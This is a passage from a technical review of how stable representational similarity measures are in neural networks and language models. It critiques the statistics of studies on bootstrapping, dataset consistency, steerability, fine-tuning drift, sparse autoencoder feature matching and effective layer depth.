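Pairwise scores are also not independent, because each model appears in many pairs. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing which language models descend from which, accounts for this when testing whether related models are more alike than unrelated ones. It shuffles the family labels across the 32 models 10,000 times, each time recomputing the gap in similarity between related and unrelated pairs. Shuffling the 496 pairwise scores instead would treat them as independent.

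### Duplicates in the bootstrap

Each bootstrap resample draws n inputs with replacement from the original n, so some inputs appear more than once. The distance between two copies of the same input is zero. With 40 inputs, a resample has on average about 20 zero distances among its 780 pairs.

That is enough to inflate a correlation between RDMs, because the zeros occur at the same places in both. In the 768-dimensional normal example, nearly all distances were close to 39, with a standard deviation of about 1. Two unrelated RDMs of this kind have a Pearson correlation of about zero, but in a bootstrap resample of 40 inputs it would be about 0.97. The Spearman correlation would rise only to about 0.07. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem by leaving out every distance between an input and its own copy. Its simulations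 confirm that the remaining distances give a good estimate of how much the results vary between samples of 40 or more inputs.

Duplicates also affect other measures:

- **Neighbour overlap.** About 63% of the points in a resample have at least one copy, which is their nearest neighbour in every network. With k = 1, two unrelated networks could therefore have an overlap of about 0.63.
- **Intrinsic dimension.** The TwoNN estimator divides by the distance to the nearest neighbour, which is zero for a duplicated point.
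- **Wasserstein distance.** Two resamples of the same data have about 48% of their mass in common, and this mass does not have to move. In the normal example, that would cut the squared floor roughly in half.

For transport distances, disjoint splits are safer than bootstrapping.

### Generalising beyond these neurons and models

Resampling the inputs shows how much a result would vary with new inputs to the same networks, but not how much it would vary with a new training run or another model. Schütt and colleagues study the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where researchers want to draw conclusions about new stimuli and new subjects. They simulated two models that predicted brain responses equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then tested for a difference on a smaller random selection. Tests that accounted only for variation between subjects wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of cases.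 The error rate rose with the number of subjects, because adding subjects made the averages more precise without correcting for a selection of stimuli that happened to favour one model.

A two-factor bootstrap resamples both stimuli and subjects. However, the obvious version overestimates the variance. Let S be the variance due to sampling subjects, C the variance due to sampling stimuli (or conditions), and N the variance due to measurement noise and to interactions between subjects and stimuli. Ignoring small-sample factors, the true variance is S + C + N. Resampling only subjects gives S + N, and resampling only stimuli gives C + N, because both include the noise. Resampling both gives S + C + 3N, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues combine these estimates so that the surplus cancels:

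corrected variance = 2 × (subjects only + stimuli only) − both.

With invented values of S = 4, C = 3 and N = 2, the true variance is 9. The three bootstraps give 6, 5 and 13, and the corrected estimate is 2 × (6 + 5) − 13 = 9. Because the corrected estimate can be too small or even negative, the method sets the larger single-factor estimate as its minimum. The uncorrected estimate is its maximum. In simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli.

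The triple counting occurs in any experiment where two sampled factors jointly determine the result, so the correction should also work when training runs replace subjects and prompts replace stimuli. But 20 training runs are expensive, and many studies have only a few models. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* had brain scans from only four people, so it shuffled stimulus labels and resampled stimuli without trying to generalise to other people. A study of three language models can likewise support conclusions about new prompts, but only for those three models.

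Neurons can be the second factor too. In *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024) show that distances computed from a random sample of neurons match the true distances on average, up to an overall scale. In their simulations, even 50 neurons could give distances that correlated well with the true ones. This holds only if the neurons are chosen at random, so it would not justify using the 50 most active ones.

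### Consistency across image collections

The largest test of how far the choice of inputs changes comparisons between models is by Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, textures, satellite images and medical scans. The models fall into three groups by training objective:

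- 30 supervised models, which learned to predict category labels.
- 20 self-supervised models, which learned from images without labels.
- 14 image-text models, which learned to match images with captions.

For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. They correlated these scores between every two datasets. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, even if all the scores are higher on one of them.

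The correlation averaged 0.756 across pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores on one dataset predict a little over half of the variance in the scores on another. The paper describes the ordering of model pairs as largely consistent, but also concludes that pairwise similarities rarely transfer between datasets. Both statements can be true if the second refers to the scores themselves, which changed considerably. The scores varied most for model pairs with intermediate average similarity.

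Consistency depended more on the training objective than on architecture or model size. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models. Image-text models were the most similar to each other but not the most consistent, so similarity and consistency are different properties.

The effect of the training objective is hard to separate from that of the training data, since all nine models trained on ImageNet-21k were supervised and only image-text models used the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues addressed part of this problem with six reference models, one convolutional network and one transformer for each objective. For each reference model, consistency was highest in comparisons with the self-supervised group. This makes architecture an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out training data. The layer might also matter, because the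 self-supervised representations usually came from a pooling layer, which may be further from the model's final task than the layers used for the other groups.

The result also varied with the measure. With a narrow RBF kernel, pairs of supervised models were more consistent than pairs of image-text models. The training objective was still the most important factor, as it was when Ciernik and colleagues used RSA.

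Aircraft photographs and two medical datasets agreed poorly with almost every other dataset, while datasets of varied everyday objects agreed well with one another. The relation between similarity and accuracy also depended on the dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers or pets, models with similar representations usually had similar accuracy, but on ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate models had dissimilar representations.

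Sampling noise probably explains little of the variation on the larger datasets. Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA on subsets of ImageNet with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 images from each of its 1,000 categories. Most versions of CKA stabilized by 10,000 images, but the most local version, which uses an RBF kernel with σ = 0.2, needed 30,000. Because the scores levelled off as the subsets grew, the test also suggests that little bias from sample size remains. The researchers also recomputed the scores of six models on 500 random subsets. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, while the local version was slightly more variable even with 30,000.

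They then capped every dataset at 10,000 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for the local version. A cap does not help with small datasets such as Flowers-102, whose standard training split has only 1,020 images. The ideal reference for the average of 0.756 would be the same correlation computed between two halves of one dataset. That correlation would probably be close to 1 for ImageNet but could be noticeably lower for the smallest datasets.

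### Evidence from language models

The closest language-model counterpart is *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026), which reports CKA between 23 language models on general text from WikiText, math problems from GSM8K and MATH, and questions from TruthfulQA. The similarities on GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively poorly, which fits the finding that consistency falls between different kinds of input. But each dataset supplied only 817 to 1,319 prompts, and the main analysis used linear CKA without the correction for self-pairs, so different chance levels could account for some of the disagreement.

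*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses RSA to measure how the average agreement between up to 16 models changes with the text. The average RSA was about 0.53 on both DCLM and FineWeb, two collections of web text. Since the collections contain similar material, comparing them is an informal version of comparing two samples from one distribution.

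Agreement fell when the text became less natural. Wu and Khosla changed 750 sentences in several ways:

| Input | Average RSA between models |
|---|---|
| Sentences with one invented word | about 0.48 |
| Lists of real words | 0.38 |
| Sentences with invented content words | 0.34 |
| Lists of invented words | 0.31 |

Unaltered sentences had the highest agreement. Each condition had the same number of sentences, so unequal sample sizes cannot explain the lower agreement on altered sentences. But the error bars are probably too narrow, because they were computed as if pairs of models were independent.

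Agreement between models also depended on how the inputs differed from one another. RSA was 0.48 across a varied set of sentences, 0.50 within groups that expressed the same meaning in different words, and 0.33 within groups that shared a grammatical structure but differed in content. These experiments show that average agreement depends on the inputs, but not whether the pairs of models that agree most on one kind of text also agree most on another. Ciernik and colleagues measured this for images.

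Other studies give more limited evidence. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, instead of activation clouds. Across 67 models and 850 documents, it found high agreement in every domain of natural text and lower agreement on generated text. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured agreement for individual six-word sentences. Agreement was higher for sentences more predictable from language statistics, but the relationship was weak (partial correlation 0.19).

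Within a single model, the direction that represents a concept can also appear to depend on the dataset. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to detect rhetorical questions in two datasets. Probes trained on one dataset worked fairly well on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the cosine between the two probe directions was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. The model may represent rhetorical questions differently in the two datasets, or the low cosine may be sampling noise. In a wide layer, many directions separate the training examples about equally well, so even probes trained on two halves of the same dataset may have a low cosine. The cosine between datasets is evidence of a real difference only to the extent that it is lower than the cosine between halves.

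### A defect of the measure or a fact about the network

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the dependence on inputs that remains after accounting for sampling noise. One view is that the inputs distort the score. Schütt and colleagues note that RDM correlations tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in all of them. For example, two vision models' RDMs might correlate on a collection of images just because half the images are dark and half are bright. Ciernik and colleagues also began with the concern that models might only appear to converge because of the datasets commonly used to compare them.

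The other view is that similarity has no meaning without an input distribution. Xiong and colleagues build the distribution into their definition, so changing the distribution changes the quantity being measured, not just the estimate. Ciernik and colleagues come close to this view, concluding that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. Wu and Khosla say that claims of convergence should specify which distinctions between inputs they cover.

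The second view is right about the definition. In the example with max(0, x) and |x|, no correction could combine scores of 1 and 0.2 into a single true similarity, because the networks agree on some inputs and not on others. A difference between scores is a defect when it comes from the estimator, for example from a chance level that varies between datasets. Such a difference shrinks with more data or a suitable correction.

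But the first view is right that a high population score does not show that the networks learned the same thing. Wu and Khosla's experiments suggest that surface features explain some, but not all, of the agreement between language models. RSA fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 when one model received the original sentences and the other received paraphrases, but it fell to 0.22 when the other model received the same words in scrambled order. If the agreement reflected only which words were present, scrambling would have made little difference. That was the case in the first layer, so agreement there may mostly reflect shared words. RSA was also 0.31 on lists of invented words, and that agreement cannot come from the words' meaning.

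A study of what two models learned in training should remove the part of their similarity score that comes from surface features, for instance by comparing the score with that of untrained networks on the same inputs. That part should stay if the question is whether later layers receive similar geometry, because those layers receive the whole representation.

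## What stability measures have shown in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers use stability scores to argue that a network will respond to an intervention, that further training has changed it, that the features they found in it are real, or that many of its layers are redundant. These claims need different comparisons, so a score that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

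### Predicting whether a model can be steered

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju asks whether stability scores can predict which models steer well. The models are sentence embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector and do not generate text. The experiment works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled sentences into two sets, A and B, and compute the stability scores on A.
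2. Train a logistic-regression probe on part of B to predict the labels, such as positive or negative sentiment.
3. Add αŵ to the embeddings of the remaining sentences in B, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and α ranges from −2 to 2.
4. Record the largest fall in the probe's accuracy. A large fall counts as good steerability.

Raju averages the results over 15 random divisions of the data. One of the scores is feature-split stability, which needs no labels. Another, called supervised stability, is the Spearman correlation between the model's RDM and a table that records whether each pair of sentences has different labels. The data are synthetic sentences with positive or negative sentiment, film-review sentences from SST-2, and sentence pairs from MNLI, whose three labels describe whether one sentence follows from the other. The scores have the following rank correlations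 with steerability across models:

| Score | Synthetic (69 models) | SST-2 (35 models) | MNLI (35 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stability | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Silhouette score | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.650 |
| Procrustes score | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| Feature-split stability | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |

Supervised stability tracks steerability closely. It measures how well the distances between embeddings separate the classes, and it is not a stability score in the usual sense because it involves no second sample, perturbation or split. The Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, two standard measures of class separation, track steerability about as well on the synthetic data. After controlling for both, supervised stability still has a partial correlation of 0.62 to 0.76 with steerability, so it contains information that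 they lack. Raju attributes this to the reliability of the class structure under perturbation, but the score does not measure that reliability.

The paper also defines a score that comes much closer to measuring stability across inputs. The score is the average absolute cosine between the direction that best separates the classes and the directions refitted on random subsamples. The steering comparison does not include this score.

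The low correlations for feature-split stability are more informative. With 35 models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.42, which is consistent with a moderate relationship but not with one as strong as the label-based score's. The MNLI correlation is reported as 0.35 and non-significant in the paper's text, but as 0.221 in its table. The table is probably right, because it lists a correlation of 0.343 across the same number of models as significant (p = 0.044), so 0.35 would be significant too.

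The higher correlation of 0.77 on synthetic data is weaker evidence than it appears, because the experiment draws 1,000 sentences with repetition from only 512 different ones, so many almost certainly appear in both A and B. Raju explains the contrast with SST-2 differently, arguing that sentiment is the main way the synthetic sentences vary, so a model whose neurons encode the overall geometry redundantly also encodes sentiment redundantly. In real text, sentiment is only a small part of the variation.

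The steering outcome may mostly reflect the accuracy of the probe. For two classes, the probe's decision depends on the sign of w · e + b, where e is the embedding. Adding αŵ to every embedding changes this value by α‖w‖, which moves each embedding a distance α relative to the probe's boundary. If every embedding is within 2 units of the boundary, a push of 2 puts them all on one side. Accuracy on two balanced classes then falls to 50%, so a probe that starts at 90% loses 40 percentage points regardless of the rest of the geometry. Every embedding is always within 2 units of the boundary if the embeddings have length 1, a common convention for such models, and the probe assigns at least one of them to each class.

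Raju's control with random directions gives some evidence of this problem. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with ŵ, so a push of 2 moves the embeddings only about 0.07 relative to the boundary. On SST-2, such pushes still caused more than a third as much accuracy loss as pushes along the probe's own direction. That would be odd unless the pushes along the probe's direction had gone far beyond the point where accuracy stops falling, or both losses were small. But Raju also reports that retrieval models often steer poorly despite competitive accuracy, which would count against this explanation. Controlling for the probe's starting accuracy would help show whether the explanation is right.

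The experiment gives good evidence that class separation predicts how a linear probe responds to a push, and that feature-split stability predicts this response poorly on real text. It does not test whether a vector changes what a language model writes.

### Detecting changes after training

Raju recommends feature-split stability for detecting whether fine-tuning or damage has altered a model. However, the drift experiments use ordinary RSA, defining drift as 1 minus the correlation between the full RDMs from before and after the change. The results therefore do not show whether the feature-split score can detect drift.

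The largest test compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models, and RSA showed about twice as much change as CKA. The gap was largest for the Llama models, where RSA showed a 34.0% change and CKA showed 6.5%. The models had 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, and the inputs were four sets of 50 prompts: facts, descriptions, instructions and conversation. Raju averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens and scaled the result to length 1.

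The paper's appendix specifies debiased CKA, so bias from self-pairs should not be the reason CKA shows less change than RSA. Without the correction, self-pairs could have made the CKA scores much too high, because the test used only 50 prompts. For example, if both models in a pair had a participation ratio of 50, uncorrected CKA would have shown a change of 12.9%, the average in this test, as about 6.5%.

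A more likely problem is that some paired models did not receive the same text. Raju applied a chat template, which adds markers around the user's message, for every model that came with one. Instruction-tuned models usually have a template, while base models often do not. The markers are nearly the same for every prompt, so they probably add a similar vector to every averaged activation. Cosine distances change when all points shift together, but CKA largely removes such a shift by centring the activations. The template could therefore explain part of the measured drift and part of the gap between RSA and CKA.

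One of the 23 pairs makes the large values look more suspicious. It compares Pythia-1B with Pythia-1B-deduped, a separate model trained on a deduplicated version of the same text, rather than with an instruction-tuned version. Its RSA change of 10.6% is the second smallest of all the pairs, which would mean that instruction tuning usually changes the geometry more than training a new model does. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the large values come from giving the two models different input text. Rerunning the comparisons with identical text for both models would test this.

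The gap between the measures also depends on the prompts. RSA shows 2.37 times as much change as CKA on factual prompts, but only 1.44 times as much on instructions. Raju suggests that tuning reorganises the geometry more broadly for inputs unlike instructions. With one set of 50 prompts per category, it is hard to tell how much of this difference is sampling noise. Comparing two sets of factual prompts would provide a baseline for that noise.

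### Whether drift predicts a loss of function

A change in geometry only matters for monitoring if it goes along with worse performance. To test whether it does, Raju added Gaussian noise at 51 levels to 26 sentence embedding models and measured the drift in geometry and the accuracy of a classifier on SST-2. Drift correlated with accuracy loss almost equally strongly under all three measures used. The rank correlations were 0.927 for RSA, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. Across 15 language models, they were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903.

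These correlations are so high partly because the noise level affects both quantities. Any measure that rises steadily with noise would also produce a high correlation. The experiment shows that geometry and accuracy both deteriorate as noise increases, but it provides little evidence about changes that reorganise the geometry without damaging it, as successful instruction tuning presumably does.

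Raju also claims that RSA gives an earlier warning than CKA, because it reached 5% drift at a lower noise level in 19 of the 26 models and at the same level in the other seven. This comparison depends on giving both measures the same threshold, although their scales differ. The average values around that point were as follows:

| Noise level | Loss of accuracy | RSA drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
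|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 32.9% | 27.1% | 39.4% |

At a noise level of 0.10, RSA is above the 5% threshold and CKA is below it, but on these averages a CKA threshold of 3.5% would have flagged the change at the same noise level. The many false alarms from Procrustes distance also depend on the threshold, because Procrustes distance takes larger values for small changes and so needs a higher one. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, Procrustes distance exceeded the threshold in 44% of cases according to the text, or 38.7% according to a figure, compared with about 7% for RSA.

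The AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it covers every possible threshold. For small changes to the models' weights, Raju computed an AUROC of 0.990 for RSA, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. RSA had a clearer advantage over Procrustes when the false alarm rate was fixed at 5%, detecting 90.2% of real changes while Procrustes detected 85.4%. This advantage is modest, and a monitoring system could probably use any of the three measures if its designer first set the threshold on unaffected models.

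### Whether the same features reappear on different data

So far the geometry has been that of whole activation clouds. Much interpretability research instead tries to break activations into meaningful parts, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that approximates each activation vector f(x) as a weighted sum of directions:

f(x) ≈ z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + ... + zₘ(x)aₘ.

The directions a₁, ..., aₘ are the same for every input, while the weights z₁(x), ..., zₘ(x) depend on the input x and are mostly zero. Each direction and its weight form a feature. A researcher interprets a feature by looking at the texts that give it a large weight, which might all be about jazz. If an SAE trained on other texts learns different features, it is much harder to argue that the features are part of the model.

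In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) test this on two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 coordinates) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 coordinates). Their full dataset contains about 90 million texts from 13 sources. For each model, they train SAEs with 16,384 features on the full dataset, on the Wikipedia-based sources, on the other sources, and on two random groups of sources.

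One study matches the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) one to one, either by direction or by activation. Two features match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or if their activations over a large set of texts have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different data, 22.0% to 48.9% of Gemini features and 29.3% to 60.7% of Nemotron features match by activation. Across both models, 26% to 59% match by direction.

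Chance cannot explain these matches, because the cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.018 and would almost never reach 0.7. Peng and colleagues also match principal components computed from the same datasets as a baseline, and at most 15% of these match, with a median of 1%. This baseline is weak because principal components with nearly equal variance can mix freely with one another when the sample changes, so their low match rate does not show that SAE features are unusually stable.

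The more useful baseline is a second SAE trained on the same data with a different random seed. It shows how many features would fail to match even if the data had no effect, so it plays a similar role to the comparison of two halves of one dataset. Peng and colleagues report this for Gemini at three SAE sizes, and also count the features that have a match in every larger SAE. All these figures are for directions:

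| Number of features | Matched with a different seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

There is no such baseline for SAEs with 16,384 features, but it probably lies between 54.5% and 87.0%. The match rates between datasets, 26% to 59%, are mostly below that range, so the training data probably affect which features an SAE finds. However, the random seed alone causes a good part of the mismatch. Some of the highest match rates may come from pairs that share training texts, because the full dataset overlaps with each of the other four.

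At 32,768 features, almost as many features have a match in all the larger SAEs as in a second SAE of the same size (the seed baseline), so most of the missing matches could be due to randomness in training. At 512 features, the gap is much larger, which suggests that very small SAEs contain many features that larger ones replace. The comparison is not exact, since a feature from a small SAE must have a match in more SAEs, but each of those also contains more candidates.

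### Common features and feature splitting

Peng and colleagues explain these results with a theory in which every embedding is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large fixed set. Suppose feature i is active in a fraction pᵢ of the texts, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the m most common. Under certain assumptions, a well-trained SAE with m features recovers every atomic feature for which

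pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. SAEs trained on two datasets should therefore share the features that are common in both.

The guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m. For m = 16,384, this is 128 features, up to a constant factor, whereas the experiments found thousands of matches. SAEs also recovered many more features in simulations than the theorem guarantees. The theory is consistent with these results, but it does not predict a match rate that experiments could test.

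As the theory implies, common features are more likely to persist in larger SAEs. For SAEs with between 16,384 and 65,536 features, a feature's frequency predicts whether it persists with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. But this would also be true without atomic features, because an SAE has more examples of a common pattern to learn from. A rare feature therefore needs more checking, for example with a second seed, before a researcher relies on it.

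Size can also make a stable feature appear to vanish. Researchers had observed that a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues looked at a feature for words starting with "a" and measured what proportion of the words with various two-letter beginnings activated it:

| Number of features in the SAE | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
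|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has separate features for words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions includes part of the general "a" direction. At 131,072 features, the SAE has room for both the general feature and the specific ones. A researcher who compared only the two smaller SAEs would have concluded that the "a" feature was unstable. The dip also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest ones, so the limit on features per text may be its main cause.

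The amount of agreement also depends heavily on how similar two features must be to count as the same. Peng and colleagues match features between the two embedding models by activation, since the models do not share coordinates. Of the 131,072 features in each model's largest SAE, about 11,000 (8%) match at a correlation of 0.7 and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The matches include features for trade tariffs and for comments in source code. This is evidence that different models represent some of the same concepts. All these results concern the final embeddings of two models, and Peng and colleagues leave the internal layers of language models to future work.

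### Matching features with optimal transport

Comparing two features by the cosine between their directions requires shared coordinates. This causes trouble when a researcher wants to follow a feature from one layer of a language model to another, because the layers may represent the same concept with different directions. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, instead compare the contexts in which features are active. To find the feature in layer B that corresponds to a feature in layer A, the method does the following:

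1. For each feature, find the K tokens in a collection of text that activate it most strongly.
2. Give each token a weight proportional to the feature's activation, so that the weights sum to 1.
3. Represent every token by its activation vector in layer A, including the tokens selected by features in layer B.
4. Compute a transport distance between the two weighted clouds, and choose the feature in layer B with the smallest distance.

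Using layer A for all the tokens solves the problem of different coordinates. Multiplying a feature's activations by a constant has no effect, because the weights always sum to 1. Cao and colleagues also prove that the distance between the clouds changes only slightly if the clouds themselves change slightly, for example because a different text collection gives different top tokens. With Euclidean distance as the cost function, it changes by at most the sum of the distances the two clouds moved.

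A small change in distance could still change which feature is closest. Let Δ be the gap between the true distances to the best and second-best matches. Cao and colleagues show that the method finds the right match if every estimated distance is within Δ/2 of its true value. This condition is very hard to meet in a wide layer because the sampling floor alone can exceed any plausible Δ.

The floor can also make the method choose the wrong feature. Suppose the cost is squared Euclidean distance, and the tokens for feature 1 form a cloud with a total variance of 100. Feature 2, the true match, has the same distribution but a different sample of tokens. In a wide layer, hardly any token in one cloud is close to a token in the other, so the estimated cost is close to 100 + 100 = 200. Feature 3 is unrelated, and its mean is 5 units from that of feature 1, but its total variance is only 50. Its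 estimated cost is about 25 + 100 + 50 = 175, so the method would choose feature 3.

The method probably still works in practice because the tokens for both features come from the same text. If features 1 and 2 respond to the same concept, many of their top tokens will be the same, and the weight on those tokens does not have to move. If half of the weight in the example is on shared tokens, the cost for feature 2 falls from 200 to about 100, making it a better match than feature 3. The method should therefore work best when K is large enough for the top tokens of true matches to overlap, and less well when the tokens for the two features come from separate collections. Repeating the matching on two disjoint collections, each shared by both features, would show how many matches depend on the particular texts.

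Cao and colleagues report that their method matches features more accurately than methods based on SAE directions or a language model's judgement, and that it distinguishes between similar features involved in adding digits. They also use the distance to simplify feature circuits, which are diagrams of how features influence one another while a model processes a prompt. One such prompt states that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. A circuit can contain hundreds of features, and researchers have usually grouped similar ones by hand. The method groups them automatically, representing each token by its activations in all layers joined together. The layers with the largest activations could dominate those distances unless the researcher rescales the activations.

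### Whether layers are redundant

Adjacent layers of a language model often have very similar geometry, which might suggest that the model has more layers than it needs. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise this similarity in a single number. For a model with L layers, let ρ(k) be the average CKA between layers that are k layers apart. The effective depth is

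D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. This is the same as 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. It equals L if different layers have a CKA of 0 and 1 if they all have a CKA of 1.

Gahtan and colleagues computed this measure for 16 language models with 10,000 passages of educational web text, averaging each layer's activations over the tokens in a passage. The results range from 1.08 to 2.30, although the models have between 6 and 64 layers. These values do not mean that the models use only one or two of their layers.

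In a transformer, each layer adds an update to the output of the previous layer, so the activations after layer i are a sum of i updates plus the initial embedding. Ignore the embedding, and suppose all the updates are uncorrelated with one another and have the same covariance matrix. Layers i and j, with i < j, then have i updates in common, and their CKA is i/j. Averaging over all pairs gives

D = 2L/(L + 1),

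which is always below 2. For 32 layers it is 1.94, even though every layer adds something entirely new. Effective depth therefore has to be compared with this reference value and not with L.

Fifteen of the 16 models had an effective depth 21% to 44% below the reference. Gahtan and colleagues attribute this mainly to correlations between the updates. Untrained models with random weights also have a low effective depth, and when effective depth is divided by L, trained and untrained versions differ by at most 0.018. The low values therefore come largely from the architecture and are not evidence that training leaves layers unused. Effective depth was also a poor guide to which individual layers researchers could remove.

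### Sampling error and other choices in the effective-depth study

The study by Gahtan and colleagues has some of the most careful sampling controls in this area. To see how chance similarity affects the measure, they simulated 32 unrelated layers with 1,024 neurons and 10,000 inputs. The effective depth should have been 32 but came out at about 8, because CKA is above zero even for unrelated layers. Its chance level with d neurons and n inputs is d/(n + d), which here is 1,024/11,024, or 0.093. This gives an effective depth of 32/(1 + 31 × 0.093), or 8.2. With only 256 inputs, the chance level would be 0.80 and the effective depth 1.24, so unrelated layers would look as redundant as those of a real language model.

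The bias was negligible in the real models, whose neurons are correlated. In seven models, correcting CKA for self-pairs changed the ratio of effective depth to L by at most 0.002. Gahtan and colleagues also resampled the passages 100 times for five models. The 95% confidence intervals for that ratio were at most 0.0003 wide, so another 10,000 passages from the same source would give almost exactly the same result.

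Other choices had much larger effects. In many language models, the first token of a passage has enormous activations. In Llama-3.1-8B they are up to 310 times as large as those of other tokens, so they can dominate the average over a passage. Gahtan and colleagues therefore tried using only the second token, and also scaling every token's activations to length 1 before averaging. The following figures show how far effective depth is below the reference value:

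| Model | Average over tokens | Second token only | Tokens scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 41.2% | 34.5% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% | 16.4% | 44.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | −17.0% | 41.6% | 34.4% |

With the ordinary average, Gemma is the only model above the reference, but this exception disappears with either of the other methods. For Llama, using only the second token lowers effective depth from about 1.47 to 1.14, a change more than 30 times the width of the confidence interval. An interval from resampling passages does not capture this uncertainty, because every resample uses the same averaging method.

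The source of the text may matter too. On the educational web text, Llama-3.1-8B has a higher effective depth than OLMo-2-7B (0.046 versus 0.036 of the number of layers). On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the order is reversed (0.035 versus 0.037). The bias of CKA cannot explain this, because correcting for it barely changes the scores on WikiText-103. Differences in passage length might, since the first token has less influence on the average in a longer passage. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on the choice of dataset, which the confidence intervals don't account for.

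Dividing effective depth by the number of layers, L, can reverse a conclusion. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower ratio tend to score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.896). But the larger models have more layers, which lowers the ratio, and effective depth itself rises from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.34 in the largest. Gahtan and colleagues acknowledge that size and depth change together in these models, and do not treat effective depth as a measure of capability.

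The ratio differed by at most 0.002 between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. This is compatible with the RSA change of about 34% that Raju found in Llama models. Raju compares a layer in the base model with the same layer in the tuned model, whereas effective depth is based on comparisons between layers within each model. If tuning rearranged the inputs in the same way at every layer, the similarity between layers would stay the same and effective depth would not change.
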